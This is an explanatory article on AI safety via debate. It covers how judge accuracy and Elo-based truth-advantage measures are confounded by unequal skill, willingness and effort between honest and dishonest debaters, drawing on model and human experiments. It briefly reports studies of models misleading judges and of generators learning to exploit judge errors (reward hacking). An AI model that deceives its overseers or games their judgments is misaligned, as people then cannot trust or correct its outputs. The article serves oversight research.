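# Unequal strength and effort between honest and dishonest debaters in AI debate

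## Debate and the assumption that the debaters are evenly matched

AI safety debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people supervising them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. AI assistants are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. RLHF works only as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Debate is meant to help raters judge outputs they could not evaluate alone, by having a capable AI system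 challenge every claim.

A critic is useful only if it can find the flaw, is willing to point it out, and makes the effort to look. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Descriptions of the method have kept this condition ever since. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) still introduces debate as a contest between two equally capable systems. In its experiments, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after, while weaker AI judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others.

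### The game

The 2018 paper illustrates the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, though the rules also allow them to give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Bob is ahead at first because Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. When the statements run out, the judge picks the winner using an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

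The debate follows a single line of argument. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. This keeps debates short. The full case for any answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints that no judge could read, but if both players always choose their best move, the one path they take through the tree is evidence about the whole of it. (In an idealised version with perfect players, this lets a judge with little computing power settle questions far harder than any it could check alone.)

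The zero-sum reward encourages debaters to be convincing, which can seem perverse. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two debaters with a shared interest could agree on lies that sound consistent. The method therefore relies on the debaters opposing each other. Training would consist of many such games, usually in self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

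### What the 2018 claim is about

The argument for debate depends on what the paper labels its central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the authors hope that at every equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own) both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They call the claim an empirical matter that has to be settled separately for each setting.

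Let *w*(*h*, *l*) be the share of debates that a given judge awards to a debater who defends the truth with strategy *h* against one who defends a falsehood with strategy *l*. The claim is that there is some *h* for which *w*(*h*, *l*) stays above one half for **every** *l*. An experiment measures a single value, *w*(*h*₀, *l*₀), where *h*₀ and *l*₀ are the strategies its two debaters used. That value is higher if the dishonest debater argues badly and lower if the honest one does. A judge who sides with the honest debater 90% of the time against one liar might never do so against a better one.

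Later theory also focuses on best play. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires honesty when both debaters are playing their best responses to each other. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee for its own protocol, in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Experiments are far from meeting either standard. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note that the theory covers only debaters whose training on the judge's verdicts has converged, whereas they simply prompted existing models to debate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and caution that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up too easily.

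The one experiment in the 2018 paper got close to optimal play by using a very small game. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, claimed different labels for it, and took turns revealing single pixels to a small neural network that acted as judge. Both ran the same search, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge, so neither had an advantage in skill or effort. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, while the judge was right on 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. When the liar did not have to commit to a label in advance and won on any wrong guess by the judge, the honest player won on only 74.4%. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because players could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not show the empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

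This shows that two equally strong players can face tasks of very unequal difficulty, and that the rules of the game affect which player has the harder task. None of it is evidence about how language models debate today.

### Assigned sides and consultancy

In the original design, the debaters choose what to argue for, so neither has to lie. Most experiments assign the sides instead. Researchers take a question with a known answer, give one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and measure judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the correct answer. Irving and colleagues had already assigned sides in their digit game, and they recommended doing the same with human debaters, who might otherwise both be inclined to tell the truth.

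By convention, the debater arguing for the correct answer is called honest and its opponent dishonest, whatever either believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a debater with the true answer need not believe it, and that one who sincerely believes the false answer might argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the truth.

Judge accuracy in debate is usually compared with accuracy in consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. A single expert argues for an answer that is correct half the time, and the judge can ask questions. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, to keep the amount of text equal. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person rates the output of an expert who may be misleading them and whom nobody contradicts. In their study with human experts, judges reached 84%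 accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy.

It is debatable how much a gap like that shows. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task they tried, but they call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object to forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse. In their own protocol, a proposer argues for its own solution and a critic is free to agree. This is closer to how one would want to use such a system, but it also removes the fixed pairing of a truth-teller with a liar that makes debates with assigned sides easy to score.

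### The common test bed

Much of the experimental work uses one set of reading-comprehension questions, *QuALITY*. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read articles and stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and write questions with four possible answers. One group of readers then answered the questions with unlimited time. Another group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the 6,737 questions. The unhurried readers also identified the best "distractor", the most tempting wrong option.

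In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the debaters experts relative to the judge by hiding the story from the judge. They used science-fiction stories, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that their judges were unlikely to have read. They kept only questions that every reader without time pressure had answered correctly but fewer than half of the rushed readers had. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the best distractor, over three rounds of at most 150 words per argument. The judge saw only the arguments and quotations from the story.

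The debates rely heavily on verified quotations. When a debater puts a passage in quotation tags, a program looks for an exact match in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. If it finds one, it marks the quotation as verified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way of knowing. Khan and colleagues tested this with a model as judge. Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not quote, and it was highest when they could only quote, since any free prose gave the dishonest debater more room to mislead. Michael and colleagues also limited how much of the story the two debaters together could reveal in each round, to at most about 1.8% of an average story.

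Quote verification therefore helps the honest side. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for other reasons. A long story offers something to quote for either answer, so models assigned the wrong one seldom concede, and hiding the story from the judge forces it to rely on the debaters. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain comes from giving the judge evidence rather than helping it reason. The choice of wrong answer also matters. Kenton and colleagues generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one instead of the best distractor, and a random wrong answer is presumably harder to defend. The dishonest debater's task can therefore differ in difficulty between two studies that both report "judge accuracy on QuALITY".

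### Four things in one number

When a judge picks the correct answer, at least four separate facts about the debate could explain it.

**Position** is how good a case the best possible debater could make for an answer, given the evidence, the rules and the judge. The 2018 claim is that false answers have worse positions than true ones. This need not hold for every question. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions where the true answer depends on many features all being present. The honest debater has to reveal every feature, while its opponent only has to avoid helping it.

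**Skill** is how well a debater finds and presents the best case available for its position. Researchers often express it as an Elo rating, a score estimated from wins and losses.

**Willingness** is whether a debater who can make the case does so. The dishonest side is at a particular disadvantage here because developers train most commercial models to be honest. Kenton and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. Carro and colleagues told each debater to keep to reasoning that fitted its side, because they feared that two truthful models would otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words.

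**Effort** is the time, reading, drafting and computation that a debater puts into a debate. The two sides can differ in effort even under the same rules. Michael and colleagues noticed that the dishonest debater often took longer to write a speech, and they held back each speech until both were ready so that the judge could not use the delay as a clue.

Effort and skill are hard to separate in AI systems. In best-of-N sampling, a model drafts N arguments and a scoring model picks the one it rates most persuasive. Khan and colleagues treat a model with sixteen drafts as a stronger debater than the same model with one. That seems right for predicting who wins, but if one side gets sixteen drafts and the other gets one, the difference comes from effort rather than from the model.

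Self-play only partly evens the match between debaters. Two copies of a model with the same number of drafts have the same general ability and budget, but they do not have equally good positions. They may also not be equally willing to argue, since only one has to defend something the model may think is false. To compare how persuasive two debaters are, Khan and colleagues swap their sides and average the results, which cancels out any advantage from the position. This cannot help with judge accuracy in self-play, because swapping two identical debaters changes nothing.

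In an invented example, two debaters argue about why Ilse, an engineer in a story, switches off her station's beacon. The correct answer is that she is saving power for the infirmary, and the false one is that she is hiding from a ship. The honest debater quotes the line that the infirmary's batteries have nine hours left.

Suppose first that the story rules out the false answer, because the last ship left a month ago and Ilse knows it. The debater defending that answer is clever and committed and has read every page, but the position is hopeless because the story contains nothing to quote in its support.

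If the story instead had Ilse check the scanner for engine traces just before she throws the switch, a good debater could build a respectable case on that line, perhaps a winning one. An unskilled debater would read the line, miss its importance and quote a passage about her trembling hands. An unwilling debater would see the line's importance but still write that, on balance, the text favours the infirmary. A debater that makes too little effort would stop reading two pages before the line, though it would have used the line well if it had read that far.

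The judge picks the infirmary all four times, and the experimenter records four correct verdicts. Only the version with the departed ship supports the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In the other three, a better or more willing debater, or another ten minutes of reading, might have reversed the result.

The honest debater can have the same faults, which makes judge accuracy come out too low. Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates in which their human judges chose wrongly and found that the honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to the error in 67% of them.

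## The advantage of arguing for the truth and how it is measured

Because judge accuracy does not show how well either debater argued, Khan and colleagues also gave each debater two skill ratings, one for arguing for the correct answer and one for arguing for the incorrect answer. The truth advantage is the gap between these ratings. It comes closer than most published numbers to measuring whether the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie holds. Several later studies used all or part of the method.

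### From win rates to ratings

Khan and colleagues start with a win rate. Two debaters argue over a set of questions with two answers each, and debater 1's win rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. The debaters then swap answers and argue the whole set again, to cancel out any advantage of position. If debater 1's average over both rounds is above one half, it is the more persuasive debater. Khan and colleagues deliberately chose a measure of skill that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct, so that it would still work on questions nobody can check.

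Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the win rates among many debaters into one number for each. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted average win rate of debater 1 is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater is expected to win 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Khan and colleagues set it at the rating of an unassisted Claude 2.1. They chose the ratings that minimised the squared error between predicted and observed win rates.

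Correct answers enter only at the next step, which treats every debater as two players. Let *C* be a debater's rating when it has the correct answer and *I* its rating when it has the incorrect one. When debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, the predicted win rate of debater 1 is

1 / (1 + 10^((*I*₂ − *C*₁)/400)).

The truth advantage of a debater is its own *C* − *I*.

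Suppose debater X has a rating of 180 when arguing for the correct answer and −20 when arguing for the incorrect one, while debater Y has ratings of 60 and −40 (these numbers are invented). X's truth advantage is therefore 200 points and Y's is 100. X should win 78% of its debates against Y when X has the correct answer and 39% when Y has it. The average is 58%, which corresponds to an overall rating about 59 points above Y's.

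In self-play, *C* and *I* belong to the same model, so the predicted share of correct verdicts, which is the judge's accuracy, depends only on the truth advantage. As far as the Elo model holds, the truth advantage and self-play judge accuracy are therefore the same quantity in different units, and anything that inflates one also inflates the other. X's 200 points correspond to an accuracy of 76%, and Y's 100 points to 64%.

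### The 2024 tournament

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models released in 2023: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some variants used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 drafts. In others, a second model criticised the draft and the debater rewrote it (critique-and-refinement). A round robin would have cost too much, so they used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records. Each debater played four matches, making 40 in all. In every match, the two debaters argued both sides of 291 QuALITY questions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged. They fitted the ratings to the resulting 80 win rates.

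The choice of model mattered more than the number of drafts. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts won 50.5% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo with 32. GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight drafts won only 18.1% of the time against GPT-4-Turbo with 32, a gap of about 260 Elo points.

In the tournament, models were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. One plausible reason is that the stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. A story usually has better evidence for the correct answer, so being good at finding passages helps a debater more when it argues for that answer.

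Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. Judge accuracy again rose with the debater's overall rating. Because accuracy and the truth advantage are linked, this result mainly confirms that the pattern carries over to new questions. Khan and colleagues describe it as weak evidence about what would happen under optimal play.

The study's best-known figures come from self-play between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts each. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. Without debate, model judges scored 48%, no better than guessing between two answers, and people scored 60%. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. The human figures come from different batches of questions, because judging a story once affects how a person would judge it again.

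### Other kinds of task

Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues repeated the measurement with five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. They used extractive tasks such as QuALITY, where the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, and closed tasks such as school mathematics, logic problems and exam questions, where everyone has the same information. In closed tasks, any advantage the debaters have over the judge must come from ability. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings.

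All five debaters had a positive truth advantage. It seemed to grow slightly with overall rating on extractive tasks but showed no clear trend on closed tasks, where the debaters also differed less in rating and in the judge accuracy they produced. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend on the debaters for information in extractive tasks and much less in closed ones. That would explain why the truth advantage on closed tasks is positive but doesn't depend much on skill. If a judge can work out the answer for itself, the debater with the correct answer tends to win however well anyone argues.

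The missing trend is weak evidence against growth, because 512 pairings are few for five debaters and several datasets. A more serious limitation is that each debater made only an opening argument, so the ratings compare how convincing true and false openings are. They cannot test the 2018 claim, which is about whether a lie survives an opponent's reply.

Elo points in the two studies are not comparable either. Kenton and colleagues divide by 500 in the Elo formula where Khan and colleagues divide by 400, so a lead of 100 points predicts a win rate of 61% instead of 64%. Kenton and colleagues also noticed that the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because a judge prefers text from its own family of models. Such a bias should have little effect on the truth advantage, because it should lower a debater's correct and incorrect ratings by similar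 amounts. It would still distort the overall ratings and any trend based on them.

### What a low incorrect rating can mean

A low incorrect rating shows that a debater usually lost when it had the wrong answer, but not whether the position was weak or the debater lacked the skill, willingness or effort to defend it. Models with the wrong answer sometimes concede outright.

Let *p* be the handicap, in rating points, that the wrong position would impose on an ideal debater facing this judge. Let *d* be whatever the actual debater loses through clumsy or half-hearted lying, beyond the faults it shows when it argues for the truth. Then, roughly,

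*C* − *I* = *p* + *d*.

Win rates determine only the sum of the advantage from arguing the true position and the advantage from the opponent lying badly (*d*). A truth advantage of 200 points could come entirely from the position, or 50 points could come from the position and 150 from *d*. Judge accuracy in self-play is 76% in both cases, but in the second, a capable and fully committed liar would lower it to 57%.

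The correct ratings cannot distinguish these cases, because a debater with the correct answer only faces opponents with the incorrect answer. If every debater in the tournament who argues for an incorrect answer is equally half-hearted, every debater who argues for a correct one looks strong. Swapping sides does not help either, since the truth advantage is by definition the difference between the two sides.

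The same doubt applies to the growth of the advantage. If more capable models are also more reluctant to lie or less practised at it, *d* rises with skill, and the truth advantage grows even though wrong answers are no harder to defend. In the tournament of Khan and colleagues, the underlying model was the strongest predictor of persuasiveness, but the four models differed in training as well as ability. A comparison of GPT-3.5-Turbo with GPT-4-Turbo therefore reflects both differences.

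Comparing variants of the same model avoids this problem, since extra drafts do not change a model's training. When Khan and colleagues gave consultants more drafts to choose from, those arguing for the incorrect answer gained more than those arguing for the correct one. They attribute this to models trained with human feedback already arguing well for the truth and poorly for falsehoods, which leaves selection more room to improve the false arguments. If that is right, *d* was well above zero before selection, at least in consultancy. In debate, the same kind of selection increased the truth advantage, presumably because the honest opponent also got better at exposing the lie.

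This is the best reason to think the growth is real. The extra drafts gave the dishonest side a chance to catch up, but it fell further behind. The evidence is not decisive, though, because a model that puts less effort into arguing dishonestly may do so in all sixteen drafts.

### What the Elo model assumes

A single rating summarizes a debater fairly only if the debater performs about equally well on every question, which Khan and colleagues state as an assumption. Suppose a judge is always right on half the questions and right 52% of the time on the rest. Overall accuracy is 76%, which gives a truth advantage of 200 points, but neither figure describes the judge's performance on either half. A single rating therefore hides the half on which the judge is close to guessing, which matters more for oversight than the average does.

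Elo ratings also assume that strength is transitive. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, with odds equal to the product of the odds in the other two pairings. Debate need not work this way, because a debater might be good at exposing invented motives but helpless against selective quotation. A could then usually beat B, B beat C, and C beat A.

The published match results allow a rough check of transitivity. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude 2.1 choosing from four drafts won 58.7% of the time against Claude 2.1 revising its argument after criticism. The revising version won 54.4% of the time against plain Claude 2.1. Multiplying the odds gives a predicted win rate of 62.9% for the four-draft version against the plain one, and the actual rate was 59.9%. The fit is fairly good, but all three debaters are the same model, so they were unlikely to beat each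 other in a circle. Khan and colleagues also computed ratings with TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system, and got the same rankings. TrueSkill also gives each player a single skill level, so the matching rankings do not test transitivity.

Ratings also depend on the judge. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo gave GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight drafts 18.1% of the wins, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave it 30.4% on the same transcripts, which shrinks the rating gap from about 260 points to about 145. Human judges also seem to differ from model judges. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings over the model judges, which gave 141 for the best debater in their human study, 79 for a Claude 2.1 variant and −60 for a GPT-3.5-Turbo variant. As these ratings would suggest, human judges were less accurate when the debate was between copies of either weaker debater than when it was between copies of the best one. But their accuracy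 was very similar for the two weaker debaters, despite the 139-point gap between them.

### Measurements with newer models

All the models in these two studies are several generations old. The closest successor is the "agent score difference" from *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025). It is the log of the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when an agent argues for it, minus the log of the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the same agent argues for that instead. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The metric applies to any oversight method, including ones without an opponent. For simultaneous debate between identical debaters, it is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy, much as the truth advantage is.

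Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured this advantage on 100 school mathematics problems. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. More persuasive debaters again had a larger advantage when arguing for the truth, while consultancy showed no significant trend. On a version of the score whose maximum is 2, debate scored about 1.4, but the judge scored 1.235 without hearing any argument. In simultaneous debate, these scores mean the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 85%, against 81% when it worked alone. Most of the measured advantage therefore came from the judge's own knowledge of arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge that their results assume models can simulate untruthful behaviour "reasonably well", which amounts to assuming that *d* is small.

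In the 2026 self-play experiments by Carro and colleagues, both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges recorded an answer before and after reading the debate. The table uses the Elo formula to convert the judges' accuracies and the 2024 headline figures into points. The points before a debate show how far the judge already leaned towards the correct answer.

| Debaters | Judge | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy after debate | Points before | Points after |
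|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 drafts | Language model | 48% | 76% | −14 | 200 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 drafts | People | 60% | 88% | 70 | 346 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 41.3% | 57.6% | −61 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 299 | 390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 305 | 230 |

The same debater has a truth advantage of 53 points with human judges and 390 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, so the number depends on the judge as well as the debater. The change from before to after is more informative. It is a gain of 114 points for human judges and 91 for GPT-5.2, but a drop of 75 for Claude Sonnet 4, which was just short of statistical significance. The gains in the 2024 rows are much larger, but the judges there could not see the story and had nearly everything to learn from the debate, whereas GPT-5.2 knew most of the answers at the start. The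 larger gains are therefore not evidence that older models were better debaters.

Two other studies from 2025 give conflicting evidence on whether the advantage grows with skill. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved prompts that told a model how to argue, in styles such as rationality, authority and deception, and kept the prompts that won most debates on QuALITY. A prompt's persuasiveness rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy (*r* = 0.892), which fits the 2024 result. But this figure comes from their smallest model and ten questions. It also includes a family of prompts that they kept deliberately inept, and including such weak debaters tends to strengthen a correlation. In a run of the same length with 100 questions, the rationality prompts led for most of the run, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last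 two generations. Each prompt has one persuasiveness rating for both sides, so it is unclear whether deception was winning debates for wrong answers.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) also fitted separate ratings by role in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, but their roles were judge and debater. More capable models had higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters, on QuALITY and two other datasets. More capable debaters apparently misled judges about as often as less capable ones did. This is hard to reconcile with a truth advantage that grows with skill, though Engels and colleagues measured general ability by a public chatbot ranking, not persuasiveness in debate. They also warn that models may argue better for some points of view than for others, regardless of which is true.

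*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* applies the two-rating method to belief, giving each model one rating for arguing for what it believes and another for arguing against it. Much of the work from 2026 does not assign sides. Since no model has to argue both sides of a question, there is no pair of ratings from which to calculate a truth advantage. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a generator and a critic on mathematics problems and tracks whether the generator learns to exploit the judge's errors. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped in the three of their five model pairings where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

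## Skill and effort among human debaters

Researchers can use human debaters to avoid the half-hearted lying that may distort results with language models. People can defend a falsehood when asked, and money or competition can motivate them to try hard. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) recommended experiments in which people replace both AI debaters, with the lessons later applied to AI. But people differ in talent, preparation and persistence, and a paid debater assigned the wrong answer may decide early that they can't win.

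### Freelance writers

Two early experiments with QuALITY questions found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) recruited writers through Upwork, a freelancing website. Of 112 applicants, 24 completed a paid trial in which they read a story and wrote ten arguments about it, and the best 14 were hired. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short passages from the story. The judges, 194 crowd workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story, the passages and the arguments for both answers.

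The passages helped judges, but adding the arguments did not. On the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, about half the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the story and the passages, and 71.7% when they also had the arguments.

Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added rebuttals. Another group of freelancers (the paper gives their number as both 10 and 12) wrote replies to the existing arguments. The judges were the better-performing half of a pilot group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They were right on 74.8% of questions with the story and passages alone, and on 72.2% after reading both rounds of arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

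In both experiments the writers earned a little over $20 an hour, including bonuses for winning over judges. Parrish and colleagues expected wrong answers to be harder to defend, so they set higher bonuses for them. In the single-turn experiment, a writer earned 10 cents for each judge who chose their answer if it was correct, and 50 cents if it was wrong. In the experiment with rebuttals, the bonuses were 20 and 75 cents. Writers defending wrong answers therefore had more reason to work hard, since each vote earned them about four or five times as much. Writers in the single-turn experiment were not told which answer was correct until afterwards, but they had read the story and could presumably tell.

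The bonuses seem to have kept the two sides' effort fairly close. In the single-turn experiment, arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, even though ten extra words raised an answer's share of the votes by about 1.2 percentage points. For the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues picked four stories at random and rated every argument about them from 1 to 10. They gave a low score when they could think of a better argument for the same answer, so a writer with a hopeless answer could still score 10. Initial arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones. The gap was wider for rebuttals, which averaged 7.9 and 7.1 respectively.

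These ratings come close to measuring how well people lie, separately from how strong the case for the lie is. They suggest that writers with wrong answers did slightly worse, mainly when they had to reply. Parrish and colleagues caution that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a rater can more easily imagine an alternative to a false argument and mark it down. The ratings could also err in the other direction, since a rater who doesn't think of the best lie will overrate a mediocre one.

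Neither paper attributes the null result to the writers. After the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither side rebutted the other. Nearly a quarter of the judges they surveyed also distrusted the arguments and ignored them. When adding rebuttals made no difference either, Parrish and colleagues pointed to the task, since some questions, such as those about a story's mood, have two defensible answers.

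Michael and colleagues put more weight on the rules. With at most one rebuttal, debaters did not have to defend a claim for long, and judges could not ask questions or be sure that a lie would be exposed. Judges could also skim the story, and may have learned more from that than from the debaters. If so, the null results are weak evidence about the debaters' skill, because better arguments cannot help a judge who isn't relying on them.

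### University debaters

Michael and colleagues changed both the rules and the participants, recruiting 19 people at New York University to serve as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, all with at least a year of competitive debating. Six belonged to the research team, and three of those had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. Competitive debaters routinely argue for whichever side they are assigned, so defending a wrong answer probably bothered few of them.

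Each debate began with the judge, who had not seen the story, giving a probability for each answer. The debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. After every round, the judge could comment, ask questions, and revise the probabilities, or end the debate.

The simultaneous opening made the dishonest debater's job harder. Michael and colleagues chose it after pilot debates, partly so that the dishonest debater would have to invent a convincing account before seeing the honest one. The judge's power to prolong a debate also helped the honest debater. In pilots where the debaters decided when to finish, the honest debater often overestimated the strength of the case so far and stopped too soon.

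The scores were logarithmic. If the judge ended with probability *p* on the correct answer after choosing to continue *t* times, the judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

A judge maximises their score on average by reporting honest beliefs and stopping when they would learn too little from another round. A debater's score was log₂ *q*, where *q* is the judge's final probability for that debater's own answer. A debater who left the judge at 50% scored −1, and one who left the judge at 25% scored −2. The scoring did not penalise debaters for length, because a penalty would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

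Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, and asked everyone to maximise their average score in each role. Dishonest debaters were therefore ranked against each other and not against honest debaters, who had an easier job. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so their incentive to do well was mostly the ranking.

The logarithmic score gives a losing debater a strong reason to keep trying. Raising the judge's probability from 1% to 10% adds 3.3 points, slightly more than raising it from 10% to 90%. But the score also rewards caution. Suppose a bold lie leaves the judge at 90% half of the time and at 1% the other half, when the honest debater exposes it. Its average score is −3.4, while a vague defence that always leaves the judge at 20% scores −2.3. The vague debater would rank higher, even though judges would be right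 100% of the time against it and only 50% of the time against the bold liar. It is unclear whether any debaters reasoned this way, but the incentive discouraged risky lies, which are the ones a test of debate most needs to include.

Between February and August 2023, the participants completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Judges were correct in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

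The consultancies also provide good evidence that these people could lie well. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters did so in only 16% of debates. The most natural explanation is that an opponent made lying harder. But the comparison does not prove that the dishonest debaters were equally good at their own task, because a consultant mainly has to hide damaging passages, whereas a debater has to explain them away after the opponent quotes them.

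The dishonest debaters took longer to write their speeches, which could reflect either high effort or a difficult task. Finding a passage that can be misread takes longer than quoting the obvious one. The extra time at least makes it unlikely that the dishonest debaters weren't trying.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often giving one debate several labels. In 46% of these debates (about 11, since the percentages fit a total of 24), the honest debater failed to present important evidence from the story. The figure for Khan and colleagues' model debaters was 67%.

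| | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Khan and colleagues, model debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Debates with a wrong verdict | 16% | 12% |
| *Of those debates:* | | |
| Honest debater used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or misread the debate | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
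| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |

The figures of 46% for the students and 67% for the models overstate how much worse the models were at making the honest case. They are shares of the wrong verdicts, and a share can rise because other kinds of error become rarer. As a proportion of all debates, poor use of evidence contributed to a wrong verdict in about 7% of the human debates and 8% of the model debates. Most of the apparent difference comes from the judges, who in the study by Khan and colleagues followed mistaken intuitions less often and could not stop a debate early.

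The honest debater's mistakes matter less on closed tasks, where the judge has all the information. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates on such tasks in which a model judge reached the wrong verdict. Poor debating by the honest side explained only three of the errors. On the logic problems, the judge's own faulty reasoning caused 11 of the 12 errors, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the false argument. A more skilled honest debater could hardly have done more in those debates.

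The error analysis of the human debates is encouraging. If better evidence would have reversed all 11 verdicts, judge accuracy would have been about 92%, close to the 92.5% ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated by asking debaters how often the official answer was disputable or wrong. They conclude that more skilled debaters could make judges more accurate, but add that dishonest debaters would presumably improve too.

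### Mistakes in the debates that the honest side won

Both teams looked for mistakes only in debates that the honest debater had lost, which almost guarantees that the honest side will look weaker. When the honest debater makes a serious mistake, a wrong verdict is more likely, and so a researcher is more likely to read the debate, whereas a serious mistake by the dishonest debater usually leads to a correct verdict, and then nobody examines it.

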